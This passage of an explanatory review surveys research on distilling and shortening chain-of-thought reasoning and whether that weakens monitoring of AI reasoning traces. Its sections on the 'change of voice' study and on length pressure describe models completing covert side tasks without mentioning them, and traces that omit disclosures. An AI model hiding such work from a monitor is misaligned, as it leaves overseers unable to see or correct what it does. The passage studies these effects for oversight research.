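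Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) varied step size more directly in *Unveiling the Key Factors for Distilling Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They had GPT-4o write each solution at six levels of detail. For example, if a town of 684 people grows by 25%, a coarse solution multiplies 684 by 1.25, while a detailed one first calculates that a quarter of 684 is 171, then adds 171 to 684. They then trained seven small student models on the solutions and measured their accuracy.

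Training on more detailed solutions helped, up to a point that depended on the student model. On grade-school problems, Gemma 2B improved from 49.7% with the coarsest solutions to 53.5% with the finest. The weaker BLOOM 3B rose from 18.2% to a peak of 23.8% at the third level, then fell to 20.9%. To test whether length explained the gains, the researchers padded the coarsest solutions with uninformative filler until they were about as long as the fifth level. Gemma scored 47.6% without the padding, 46.6% with it, and 52.9% with finer steps.

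This result makes instruction research harder to apply to models. According to that research, beginners need the full solution and experts are bored by it, but here the stronger student models made better use of fine detail and the weakest did best with an intermediate level. A small model may be limited less by lack of practice than by how complicated a text it can learn to reproduce, a limit with no close parallel in human pupils. The differences are also small, often a point or two, with run-to-run variation of about the same size.

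Other comparisons find smaller effects. *Conscious Data Contribution via Community-Driven Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2025) compared detailed traces with minimal ones and with summaries by two models of different sizes, and found small differences in accuracy with no clear pattern. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) popularized the best-known claim, that small models learn better from short traces than from long ones. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) reran that paper's experiments with its own code and data, and added the student's score before distillation, which the original comparison lacked. In most configurations, distillation had made the student worse at mathematics, so the original ranking of teachers largely reflected how much each one lowered the student's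 score.

Kajitsuka and colleagues then picked reasoning puzzles on which small models had more to learn. Distillation from both the short and the long teacher helped on ten of these, but only two showed the expected pattern of the smallest students doing better with the short teacher. These results make the advice to train small models on terse traces look much less secure, but they don't refute it, because they come mostly from single runs on small test sets.

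These three studies also scored only the students' answers, so they don't show whether a student had adopted its teacher's step size.

### Copying the manner without the knowledge

A student model might copy the form of its teacher's reasoning but get the content wrong. To check for this, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on DeepSeek-V3.2's solutions to medical exam questions. They then had another model, Kimi-K2.6, judge each step of the student's traces on 1,273 test questions. They gave the judge the question, the correct answer and a single step, and told it to ignore tone and confidence and assess only whether the step was factually correct.

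Training raised the model's accuracy from 72.9% to 76.3%, and from 74.7% to 84.4% with voting over 64 answers. But the share of steps with a factual error also rose, from 30.6% to 50.3%, excluding steps the judge was unsure about. Only 17.3% of the teacher's steps were wrong.

After training, errors rose most in steps that raise or weigh a possible diagnosis, where they roughly doubled from 31.1% to 61.8%. In the other kinds of reasoning step, such as ruling out an option, they rose by 16 to 20 percentage points. Even on questions that the model answered correctly both before and after training, the error rate in its reasoning steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. Developers commonly filter training traces by whether the final answer is correct, and that filter would let most of these errors through.

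A sceptic might attribute this result to the judge, and Jiang and colleagues tested that objection in several ways. With other judges, the absolute error rates differed, but they still rose by 8 to 20 points. Hiding the correct answer from the judge left a similar gap. A clinical expert who reviewed 150 steps without knowing their source found errors in 27.4% of the original model's steps, 40.7% of the trained model's and 2.4% of the teacher's. The direction of the effect seems secure, though "half of all steps are wrong" shouldn't be taken literally.

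The trained model picked up its teacher's style. It wrote smoother prose where the original model often wrote numbered lists, and its traces shrank from an average of 8.8 steps to 7.0. It used cautious words about as often as before, although it now had far more reason to be cautious. In effect, it learned the style of a clinician's reasoning without learning enough of the medicine behind it. The inheritance view would predict this for a student that copies an expert's leaps before it has the expert's skill. The study didn't vary step size, so it can't show whether terser writing caused any of the errors.

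The effect depends on the subject and the model being trained. It was smaller in Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Errors didn't rise on a school science test, where a short explanation is closely tied to the answer. The error rate of Mistral-7B, which started with much less medical knowledge, fell from 56.5% to 49.1% after training.

These are factual errors, and they don't make the trace unfaithful. When a model reasons from a false belief about a drug, a faithful trace includes the false step. Some evidence even suggests that the trained model relied on its trace more than the original model did. When the researchers asked for an answer before any reasoning, the trained model was less committed to its eventual choice than the original had been, so it wasn't simply deciding first and justifying the decision afterwards. A monitor looking for bad intentions might lose little,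 but one that checks the argument for mistakes, as the jury in the security-flaw study had to, would face many more of them, in text that sounds just as careful.

### A change of voice

*Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (Yong, Arnav and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to linking training text with monitorability, though it changed the style of the text and not its subject. The researchers took 15,000 mathematics problems that gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, had solved correctly but couldn't solve without writing out its reasoning. They had GPT-5.5 rewrite each of the model's traces in the voice of a different character and keep the final answer. Then they fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b to reason in whatever voice the prompt described. None of the characters was malicious, and none of the examples involved hiding anything from a monitor.

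The model then had to do a second task alongside each test question. For instance, it had to complete a covert coding task while working on a mathematics problem, or solve an unrelated physics problem while answering science questions. A monitor built from GPT-5.5 used the main question and the trace to judge whether the model was pursuing something else. In the condition relevant here, nobody told the model to conceal its reasoning about the second task.

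Averaged over these tests, monitorability (g-mean²) fell from 0.94 for the original model to 0.68 for the retrained one. If we assume that the monitor correctly passed 95% of innocent traces, which is about what the researchers calibrated it to do, the fall corresponds roughly to this:

0.94 ÷ 0.95 = 0.99 of the side tasks caught, before training

0.68 ÷ 0.95 = 0.72 caught, after training

The retrained model also wrote less, which could have given the monitor less evidence, but the gap remained when Yong and colleagues compared traces of similar length. Based on the transcripts, they think the model was completing the side tasks without mentioning them.

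This is a different kind of copying from the one the inheritance view describes, because the training traces contained no side tasks and so no omitted disclosure to imitate. The model apparently learned something more general. It also became better at following unrelated instructions about its trace, such as putting "meow" between all the words, which suggests that it had learned to treat the trace as something to compose. A model that composes its trace for a reader may leave out material that doesn't fit. This is only a guess, because Yong and colleagues haven't identified the mechanism. The before-and-after figures also include any effect of fine-tuning on traces rewritten by another model, which could occur even without the characters. OpenAI's finding that model-generated data can increase control over the trace suggests that such an effect is possible.

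Still, the result weakens the earlier doubt that a habit learned from calculations would spread to disclosures, because training only on mathematical reasoning changed what a model disclosed about something unrelated. Nobody has tested whether training on reasoning with missing steps would have the same effect as the change of voice did.

The effect of training on monitorability still depended on what the model could do without writing. On physics side tasks that it could solve without writing, its monitorability was 0.16 below the original model's, but on those that required written reasoning the difference was only 0.07. After the same training, a much larger model, Kimi-K2.6, was harder to monitor on multi-step tool-use tasks when they took few steps, but close to fully monitorable when they took many. The training text seems to have changed the written reasoning that the models didn't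 need, while leaving most of what they did need.

### What developers keep and throw away

Developers of commercial models choose and edit the reasoning traces that a model first learns from. For the full R1 model, DeepSeek gathered outputs from R1-Zero and processed them for readability. In a later round, it removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. Qwen3's developers removed traces that were incomprehensible, contradicted their own answer, or showed signs of guesswork.

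Each of these filters has an obvious justification, and readable traces are easier to monitor. But the filter for guesswork worries me slightly more than the others. Suppose the colleague's note on 17 × 24 had been right. A trace that reads "I'm not sure, but the note says 408, so I'll go with that" is guesswork by most standards, but it also clearly discloses where the answer came from. A filter that deletes this trace and keeps one with a tidy multiplication teaches the student that good reasoning doesn't mention notes. I don't know of any measurement of how often this happens.

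Some recipes also select for brevity. For one set of questions about images, *Teaching the Way, Not the Answer* (2026) describes sampling several solutions from two strong teachers and keeping the shortest correct one. Since this involves no reward, a developer could do it and truthfully say that it had never penalised long traces, even though the student would be trained only on the shortest correct solution sampled for each question.

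The same recipe has an optional fallback for questions that the teachers can't solve. The teacher is given the correct answer and writes a chain of reasoning that leads to it, but the stored example omits that the teacher was given the answer. If the reasoning is sound, a student can learn some real mathematics from it. But it sets the wrong example for disclosure, because it presents reasoning that started from the answer as a derivation. The longer trace in the first section has the same fault, though here the arithmetic is correct. A filter that checks final answers can't catch this, because the teacher started with the correct answer.

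### Whether reinforcement learning overwrites the style

Fine-tuning is rarely the last stage, so an inherited style matters only if it survives reinforcement learning. The scoring formula gives some idea of when it would. Say a model writes 16 attempts at a problem, 8 in large steps and 8 in small ones. All the small-step attempts are right, but only half of the large-step ones are. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so a correct attempt gets an advantage of +0.58 and a wrong one −1.73. Averaged over each style:

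small steps: +0.58

large steps: (4 × 0.58 − 4 × 1.73) ÷ 8 = −0.58

Training pushes the model towards small steps. But if all 16 attempts are right, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the problem doesn't push the model towards any style. This fits the parity experiments, in which reinforcement learning removed only the omissions that led to wrong answers.

The reward influences disclosures less than it influences steps. Mentioning the colleague's note hardly ever changes whether the answer is right, so the reward does little to encourage or discourage it.

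Monitorability often improves early in reinforcement learning, which some researchers have called a free gift. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, examined when this improvement occurs. They trained Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 on different sets of problems, rewarding only correct answers and correct format, and then measured g-mean², mostly with hint tests. The table gives average gains across the two models.

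| Problems used in training | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All types together | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early figures probably overstate the gains somewhat, because each is the highest score reached in the first 300 steps, and a score that only fluctuated would also peak above its starting point. The differences between rows are more informative. Training on science problems did little on average, and it made Qwen3-4B noticeably easier to misread on some tests. Greater skill does not explain the changes in monitorability, since accuracy and monitorability rose together in some subjects and moved in opposite directions in others.

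Unlike in the distillation studies, the training data here consisted of problem sets that supplied questions and a way of checking answers. The model wrote all the traces itself, so it had no one else's steps to copy. Xiong and colleagues found that higher monitorability went with less varied responses and more attention to the prompt. The drop in variety looks more like the model settling on one of its existing ways of reasoning than learning a new one. If so, the traces it started from still matter, because they determine which ways of reasoning it can settle on.

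Both models had already learned from long reasoning traces before the experiment began. The experiment therefore doesn't show what reinforcement learning would do to a model that had started from terse traces, which is the case the inheritance view is about.

After 600 steps on the other problem types, adding 600 steps of instruction-following problems, which ask for answers that meet checkable constraints, raised the best score from 0.54 to 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.42 to 0.57 for the smaller model. This is a little surprising after the study of characters' voices, because a model that follows instructions better might also control its trace better and so be harder to monitor. The most likely reason for the difference is that Xiong and colleagues rewarded answers that met the constraints, whereas Yong and colleagues trained the wording of the trace itself. Rewarding the answer gives a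 model reason to read its prompt closely and perhaps to mention a hint it finds there.

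## Where the computation goes when steps are left out

When a model stops writing a step, it may still do the step internally, use a shortcut that usually gives the same result, or fail to do the step and get the answer wrong. Someone can notice the wrong answer in the last case. In the first two, the answer is usually right, but the trace no longer shows how the model reached it.

Under the inheritance view, many skipped steps should end in failure, while under the ability view, the network should do them silently. According to instruction research, a practised model may also no longer do the step in any form. To find out which of these happens, researchers have deleted steps from training text and examined the resulting networks.

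### Deleting a trace a few tokens at a time

The best-known way to move written steps inside a network is *stepwise internalisation*, which Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) introduced in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*. It begins with a model that has learned to write full solutions. The developer deletes a few tokens from every training solution, trains the model on what remains, deletes a few more, and continues until only the question and the answer are left. At each stage, training minimises:

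loss = −ln P(remaining steps and answer | question)

Take 12 × 34, which long multiplication splits into 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360. The researchers wrote every number back to front, because models find the digits easier to predict in that order. So 48 becomes 8 4, and 408 becomes 8 0 4. With one token deleted at each stage, the schedule looks like this:

| Stage | Steps the model learns to write | Answer |
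|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | None | 8 0 4 |

In the real runs, Deng and colleagues deleted eight tokens per pass through the training data. A full solution to a nine-digit multiplication has 246 tokens, so deleting them all takes about 31 passes. The table below gives the accuracy of GPT-2 Small, an old model with 117 million parameters and 12 layers.

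| Digits in each number | Trained on answers only | Steps gradually deleted | Steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 1% | 95% | 100% |
| 7 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| 9 | 0% | 99% | 100% |

The models in the two middle columns both write only the answer when tested. They differ only in whether the steps ever appeared in their training text. A small network can therefore learn to do a 246-token calculation without writing it out, but apparently only if it trains on the written steps.

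The method worked less well on the grade-school word problems in GSM8K. Mistral 7B got 38% right after training on answers only, 51% after training with the schedule, and 68% when it wrote its steps. Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, gained only three points from the schedule (28% to 31%) and scored 74% with written steps. The models seem to have lost much of the reasoning that the schedule removed from their written output.

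The schedule is also fragile. When the team deleted 16 tokens per pass instead of eight, training on seven-digit problems failed. They also had to delete extra tokens at random about 2% of the time to make the changes less abrupt. Without this, the model never properly recovered from a collapse partway through. Of two nine-digit runs that differed only in their random seed, one succeeded and the other failed. The model couldn't learn to solve 11-digit problems with the whole trace deleted, although it still got over 70% of them right with part of it deleted.

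### Which end of the trace to delete first

Deng and colleagues deleted the steps of each trace starting from the beginning. Deleting from the end gave much worse results. They suspect this is because the last steps depend on all the earlier ones, and a network that stops writing them has only a few token positions before the answer in which to work them out. If the early steps are deleted first, the network can spread the work across all the positions of the question.

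In research on worked examples, this is called forward fading. Early studies of people mostly favoured the opposite order, and later work found that the position of the faded steps mattered little. The network can do only a limited amount of computation between the last written token and the answer, a limit that pupils don't have. Advice about the order in which to fade steps for people therefore doesn't carry over to this kind of training.

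A mathematical result supports removing the early steps first. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study a version of the parity task in which only some of the numbers in a list count, and the model has to learn which. With eight relevant numbers, the full solution multiplies them in pairs to get four products, multiplies those in pairs to get two, and multiplies those two to get the answer. The researchers blank out the four products, then the two, which makes three training stages including the full solution. For k relevant numbers, this schedule takes log₂ k stages, compared with k − 1 when steps are removed one at a time. They prove that a simplified transformer trained this way learns the task from a manageable number of examples, with each layer learning to compute one level of products. They also prove that the same general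 kind of training fails when the model is trained only on answers.

When the network has absorbed only part of a trace, the steps missing from the text are the first ones. At stage 3 of the example, the model writes 360 and then 408, and a monitor can recover the missing 48 by subtraction. But an agent may interpret its instructions and choose a plan in its first steps, and a monitor can't recover that interpretation or plan as easily from the steps that follow.

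### What a network computes when it multiplies silently

Correct answers don't show how a network computes them, so Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) studied the internal computation of one network in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* They used the same schedule to train a tiny transformer, with two layers and four attention heads, to multiply four-digit numbers, and it got every test problem right. A network with the same architecture trained only on answers got less than 1% right, as did a 12-layer version also trained only on answers.

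The successful network works in columns. For 12 × 34, scaled down from the four-digit problems, the method would be:

> Units: 2 × 4 = 8.
>
> Tens: 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so the digit is 0 and 1 carries over.
>
> Hundreds: 1 × 3 + 1 = 4.

As the network reads the question, its first layer combines pairs of digits and stores information about their products at various token positions. When the network writes a digit of the answer, its second layer looks up the products for that column. Bai and colleagues found this by tracking which tokens each part of the network reads. They also changed single digits of the question and checked which digits of the answer changed. They could read the total for each column, including the carry, from the network's internal state with a simple linear formula, much more accurately than from the failed network's.

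The training traces used rows, as in 48 + 360, but the network, as the team reconstructed it, uses columns and doesn't seem to use 48 or 360 at all. If someone asked such a model to fill in its missing steps and it wrote "12 × 4 = 48, 12 × 30 = 360", the arithmetic would be right and a monitor could check it, but it would be a poor record of what the network did. The reconstruction is probably the best evidence so far for the point from instruction research that adding lines back can make a trace less faithful, though it is partial and covers only one very small network.

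The network trained on answers alone got about 81% of individual digits right but almost no complete answers. It quickly learned the digits at the two ends of the answer but never learned most of the middle ones, which depend on many more products of digit pairs. The network was large enough for the task, since Bai and colleagues then trained another of the same size to predict the column totals internally as well as the answer, and that one reached 99% accuracy without seeing a written step. A developer who knows which intermediate results matter can therefore train a model to calculate internally without first giving it written steps and then removing them.

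In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) disputes part of Bai and colleagues' diagnosis. Bai and colleagues attribute the difficulty of multiplication to the need to combine digits that are far apart. Wei argues that this distance comes from writing the numbers in a line and processing them with a transformer. If a grid holds all the digit products, each operation involves only neighbouring cells. A 321-parameter network that repeatedly updates such a grid learned from numbers of up to 6 bits and then multiplied 4,096-bit numbers without error. Transformers given the same grid failed.

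Wei's result shows that the difficulty of doing a step silently depends on the network as well as the task. But steps in sequence are still necessary. The grid network needed 4,106 updates for the 4,096-bit numbers, so it did a long calculation that nobody would read.

### When the network finds a shortcut

A network may also replace a calculation with something that works only on familiar problems. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) looked for this in tasks where a model has to keep track of a changing state. One of them is a counter that returns to zero after reaching a maximum, much like the days of the week. Starting on a Monday and moving forward 3, 5 and 6 days, a full trace would write:

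> Thursday. Tuesday. Monday.

A network can add 3, 5 and 6 in parallel to get 14, which is exactly two weeks, without working out each intermediate day. This shortcut is always right if the network handles every possible total correctly. A network trained mostly on mid-sized totals could learn a version that fails on very large or very small ones.

The results fit this account. As the researchers deleted more of the trace, accuracy fell on inputs whose totals were unusually distributed. With the number of parameters fixed, wide networks also absorbed the steps more reliably than deep ones. Extra depth should have helped more if the networks were replaying the written steps one layer at a time. Tsilivis and colleagues also cite *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) for the finding that silent reasoning can overfit to specific patterns and fail to generalise.

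A monitor could see where the count went wrong if the steps were written out. When the model uses a shortcut instead, it answers familiar problems correctly and unfamiliar ones incorrectly, but the written reasoning looks the same in both cases. Someone who tested the model on familiar problems would think it had mastered the skipped steps.

In some experiments in the same study, a network learned to perform steps silently from a single fixed mixture of long and short traces, without a schedule for removing steps. Ordinary training text has no such schedule either, but it is a similar mixture because some authors write out steps that others omit. This makes it more plausible that pretraining can teach silent steps, as the earlier explanation of perplexity and no-CoT capability suggested, though the experiments used only artificial tasks.

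### What accuracy can and can't show in larger models

Nobody can yet analyse a large model as thoroughly as a two-layer one, so claims that a practical model has internalised its reasoning are usually based on its answers. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) make such a claim in *TwT* ("Thinking without Tokens"). They first train a student model on full reasoning from several teacher models. The teachers then shorten that reasoning, using the student's own attempts as a guide, and the student trains on the shorter version. Finally, it trains on answers alone. This is close to adaptive fading, except that the teachers match the student's way of writing and remove steps whether or not it has mastered them.

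The table shows Mistral 7B after each stage. The figures in brackets are the average number of tokens it wrote.

| Stage | Mathematics | Common-sense questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 46.5% (295) | 73.3% (141) | 54.8% (291) |
| Compressed reasoning | 47.0% (169) | 74.9% (84) | 56.5% (154) |
| No reasoning | 47.9% (12) | 76.2% (8) | 57.1% (48) |

Accuracy rose slightly as the reasoning disappeared. When the team skipped the compressed stage, accuracy was slightly lower than after full reasoning alone, at 46.4%, 72.2% and 54.5%. Reducing the reasoning gradually therefore seems to help here too, although the differences are small.

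Xu and colleagues conclude that the student has turned explicit reasoning into a habit, but they didn't examine its internal computation. Each stage also gives the student more training on the same kind of question, which alone could raise accuracy. Common-sense questions may never have needed much written reasoning. The mathematics problems are variations on two smaller collections, so the student could replace some of the calculation by recognising a familiar type of problem. These students don't need written reasoning on these tests, but the results fit a shortcut as well as they fit silent reasoning.

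In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (November 2026), Kim, Jung and colleagues do look inside their students, which are smaller, with up to 1 billion parameters. They trained the students on solutions from teachers that, like those of Lan and colleagues, ranged from long-winded to brief. They trained only *adapters*, small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model, so they could see exactly what distillation had changed. By "thinking" they mean the style of long solutions written as a monologue, with remarks such as "wait".

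Students of the long-winded teachers shared a small region of their adapters, 5 to 8 of the 16 directions in which each adapter could change a layer. Removing this region left only 3% to 4% of the reflective remarks on average. On 200 competition problems, the average trace shrank from 4,820 tokens to 1,075, and accuracy rose from 13.9% to 24.7%, still below the 26.9% the same students had scored before distillation.

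The accuracy figures suggest that the long traces had helped these students little, so the missing reasoning need not have moved inside the network. Many traces repeated themselves or hit the length limit, and removing the style mostly returned the students to their earlier performance. When Kim and colleagues put the region into students of the brief teachers at twice its normal strength, the "waits" came back, but the students rarely finished a solution.

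The region is less distinct than these figures suggest. Removing random directions of similar strength sometimes worked nearly as well, and style could be separated from length in only one of the three teacher pairs. But the study shows that a student model can store a writing style without the skill that goes with it, as the medical student models taught by DeepSeek-V3.2 did. A shorter trace from such a student may therefore be missing only mannerisms, and not computation that has moved elsewhere.

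### Which omissions make written reasoning unnecessary

The schedules above delete steps by design, while people writing ordinary text skip them for convenience. Prystawski and colleagues found that written steps help mainly with variables that never appear together in training. This helps predict which skipped steps a model can learn to work out without writing them down.

Their example is the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" Pages about France name Paris, and pages about Paris describe its climate, but few pages put "France's capital" next to "oceanic climate". A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can use two connections it knows well. In general, if A affects C only through B, then:

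P(C | A) = sum over every value of B of P(B | A) × P(C | B)

Suppose B is true 90% of the time when A is, and C is true 80% of the time when B is true and 10% of the time when it is false. Then:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

A model trained on examples of A with B and of B with C can reach 0.73 for the probability of C given A if it writes down a value for B and continues from there, with its answers averaged over several attempts. A model that has to answer immediately has no examples of A and C together to draw on. In the experiments, such models tended to fall back on how common C was overall. If C is true 30% of the time, the model would answer about 0.3, as if A were irrelevant.

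The written steps had to be relevant, since writing values for unrelated variables didn't help. The training text also had to group variables that influence each other. When Prystawski and colleagues grouped them according to the wrong network of influences, the models learned few useful connections to chain together. And when each sample showed nearly all the variables at once, writing steps brought no real improvement over answering directly. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) cites a related finding that models struggle to combine two facts without writing out steps when those facts appear in different paragraphs of the training text.

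This suggests that frequency matters a great deal for omitted steps. Thousands of algebra solutions go from 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5 to x − 6 = 5, so a model sees those lines together often enough to learn the jump. But an "it follows that" in a research paper may connect two statements that appear together nowhere else. A model that copies this kind of jump has had almost no chance to learn the missing steps.

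If this is right, when training text often omits a step, models should learn to do that step correctly without writing it out, which is consistent with the ability view. They should fail when the omission is rare, consistent with the inheritance view. The experiments used small models and simple variables, and nobody has tested this prediction by sorting the omissions in real text by frequency.

It also bears on disclosure. Training text has many examples of people receiving a figure from a colleague and then using it, so the note and the answer "398" are very closely associated, and a model can go from the note to the answer without a written step.

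### Do more capable models still use what they write?

If models can learn to do so much silently, the steps they still write might not affect the answer. Lanham and colleagues found some evidence for this. Larger models often depended less on their traces, and cutting or altering the trace changed fewer of their answers. Xin reports the opposite in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (October 2026), for a task that requires steps.

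The task is to keep track of four letters in four boxes while pairs of boxes swap contents, and to write the full arrangement after each swap. Xin let a model continue from its own steps after replacing one of them with a wrong but possible arrangement. In this example, the edit changes the second step:

| | Correct trace | Trace after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A B C D | A B C D |
| Swap boxes 1 and 2 | B A C D | B A C D |
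| Swap boxes 2 and 3 | B C A D | **D C A B** |
| Swap boxes 3 and 4 | B C D A | D C B A |
| Swap boxes 1 and 4 | A C D B | A C B D |

A model that relies on its written steps will answer A C B D, while one that has worked out the answer separately should return to A C D B. There are 24 possible arrangements, so a guess is right 4.2% of the time. The next table gives results for the Qwen3 models after post-training.

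| Parameters | Right without writing, two swaps | Right without writing, four or more swaps | Followed the edited step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.7% | 4.3% | 17.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 23.3% | 5.0% | 85.4% |
| 4 billion | 46.3% | 4.8% | 91.3% |
| 8 billion | 44.7% | 5.1% | 94.1% |
| 14 billion | 58.3% | 3.9% | 99.6% |

Larger models followed their written steps more often, and the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families showed the same pattern. Across all 25 models tested, how often a model followed the edit had a correlation of 0.99 with how accurately it could write the steps itself. Some of this is automatic, because a model that can't keep track of the boxes can't follow an edit either. But the trend remained when Xin counted only problems on which the model's own steps had been correct up to the edit. On those problems, the smallest model in the table followed 43.5% of edits.

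Xin reconciles this with the older finding by separating tasks a model can do without writing from those it can't. If a model can get the answer silently, its trace may be redundant. Without writing, none of these models could beat guessing on problems with four or more swaps, so the calculation happened in the trace. On this account, as a model improves, its trace becomes redundant only for problems it can now solve silently. Xin expects models to eventually rely less on short chains as they get better at two-swap problems.

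There is little sign of that fall so far. The 14-billion-parameter model could solve 58% of two-swap problems silently, yet it followed all but about seven of 1,800 edits. Even if all seven were among the 300 two-swap problems, it followed the wrong written step in more than 97% of them, including many it could probably have solved silently. A model evidently doesn't ignore a written step just because it can do without it.

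This is good evidence against the strong claim that models stop using their traces as they become more able, but only for models of this size. Xin tested no model above 14 billion parameters and turned off Qwen3's long reasoning mode. GPT-6 Astra can solve much harder mathematics problems without written steps than its predecessor could, so it may handle far more than two swaps that way. The edit test also can't rule out other computation alongside the trace. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes earlier work in which models followed the written procedure and tried a shortcut at the same time, with the two routes meeting in the later layers. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) adds that some written reasoning is rationalisation after the fact.

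Whether a model follows a written step also has little to do with whether it would have written that step itself. Xin's prompt included three examples with every arrangement spelled out, so the models had a clear instruction to write each one. Stepwise internalisation instead trains a model to leave steps out, so afterwards there are no written intermediate steps to edit.

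## Do shorter chains of thought tell a monitor less?

Longer traces take more money and time to generate, so developers have good reason to train models to write shorter ones. If shorter traces also give a monitor less evidence, this training weakens oversight. Under the inheritance view, a model that learns to be terse in calculations could become terse in everything else it writes. The ability view implies that a model can leave out only the steps it can do silently, so hard reasoning should stay in the trace. Instruction research suggests that much of the missing text was redundant and that a capable monitor can do without it.

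Nearly all the evidence comes from length pressure in reinforcement learning and almost none from training on coarse text, which could have different effects. A length reward depends only on the total length, so the model can shorten its trace by dropping repeated checks, steps of a calculation or a sentence about a hint. Developers combine this reward with one for correct answers, which protects the steps the model needs, whereas a textbook author leaves steps out without knowing who will read the book. The models in these experiments also wrote long traces before the pressure began. The results can therefore show what information a monitor loses when traces get shorter, but not whether training on coarse text would cause the same losses.

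### More reasoning and smaller models

Developers can lengthen a trace without further training by running a model at higher reasoning effort. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which presents work by Guan and colleagues, reports that models generally became easier to monitor as they wrote more. In almost every setting, monitors also did much better with the trace than with only the model's actions and answers.

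Model size matters too, since a larger model can do more of its reasoning without writing it out. The team trained a family of models spanning a hundredfold range of pretraining compute and gave each the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding. They then ran every model at several levels of effort and compared the monitorability of models that scored equally on capability tests. In general, a developer could replace a large model at low effort with a smaller model at higher effort, which had similar capability and was easier to monitor.

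OpenAI calls the price of this swap a *monitorability tax*. Suppose a large model uses 10 units of computation per token and answers in 200 tokens, while a small one uses 2 units per token and needs 1,500 tokens:

large model: 10 × 200 = 2,000 units

small model: 2 × 1,500 = 3,000 units

The developer uses 50% more computation, and the monitor gets 7.5 times as much text. OpenAI also counts a small loss of capability as part of the tax, because the large model would have scored slightly better with the extra computation. The size of the tax is uncertain, because the team trained each model only once and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend well. Users would also wait longer for some answers.

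A developer can also ask for more reasoning afterwards. Guan and colleagues asked the models follow-up questions, such as whether a hint had played a meaningful part in the answer, and showed the monitor the new reasoning. This helped most when the original reasoning effort was low. It helped less when the monitor saw only the model's reply to the follow-up question, without the reasoning behind it. Follow-up questions can therefore recover some disclosures that are missing from a short trace, though OpenAI describes these results as preliminary.

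GPT-6 Astra's lower monitorability came mostly from its shorter traces. When OpenAI excluded empty traces and compared short ones of equal length, Astra was no harder to monitor than its predecessor, Sol, on a test about missing medical evidence and only slightly harder on a sabotage test. But on a test of destructive actions, as on the one about patients' opinions, Astra was harder to monitor even when it wrote at length. More text doesn't help a monitor if the model uses it to build a separate justification.

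None of these comparisons isolates the effect of brevity. A model at higher effort both reasons more and writes more, and Astra differs from Sol in many ways. To find out what happens when a model must fit its reasoning into less space, researchers have to train the same model with and without length pressure.

### Three ways to reward a shorter trace

The most thorough experiment of this kind is *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, by Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues. They used three existing methods to train Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 thinking model on about 2,200 competition math problems.

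*ThinkPrune* cuts off every attempt at a fixed limit, here 3,000 or 4,000 tokens:

reward = 1 if the text up to the limit gives the correct answer, otherwise 0

A model that already finishes within the limit is under no pressure to write less.

*L1* puts a target in the prompt, such as "Think for 512 tokens", and penalises any departure from it:

reward = correctness − α × |target length − actual length|

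Correctness is 1 or 0, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Writing too little costs as much as writing too much.

The *group length penalty*, or GLP, compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same problem:

length score = 0.5 − (length − shortest length) ÷ (longest length − shortest length)

reward = correctness + β × length score

Here β is the weight of the length score. A positive length score counts as zero when the answer is wrong, so wrong answers get no bonus for being short.

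The GLP formula rewards a model more for cutting a long recheck than for cutting a short disclosure. If the attempts at a problem range from 200 to 1,200 tokens, dropping a 300-token recheck from a correct attempt raises its length score by 0.3, while dropping a 10-token disclosure such as "I'm relying on my colleague's note here" raises it by 0.01. Rechecks should therefore disappear well before disclosures. The training problems also contained no planted notes or hints, so a model could stop disclosing them only as a side effect of the training.

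Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested each L1 model with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens. With ThinkPrune and GLP, this makes five settings for each of three base models, or 15 in all. Nine of the 15 come from three trained L1 models, so those nine aren't independent results.

### How well the trace predicts other decisions

Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured faithfulness by how much a trace helps others predict the model's decisions on similar questions. The questions came from seven datasets, most of which ask for a prediction about a person, such as whether a patient has diabetes. Three other models acted as predictors, first without the trace and then with it. The score is the *normalized simulatability gain*, or NSG:

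NSG = (a_cot − a_no) ÷ (1 − a_no)

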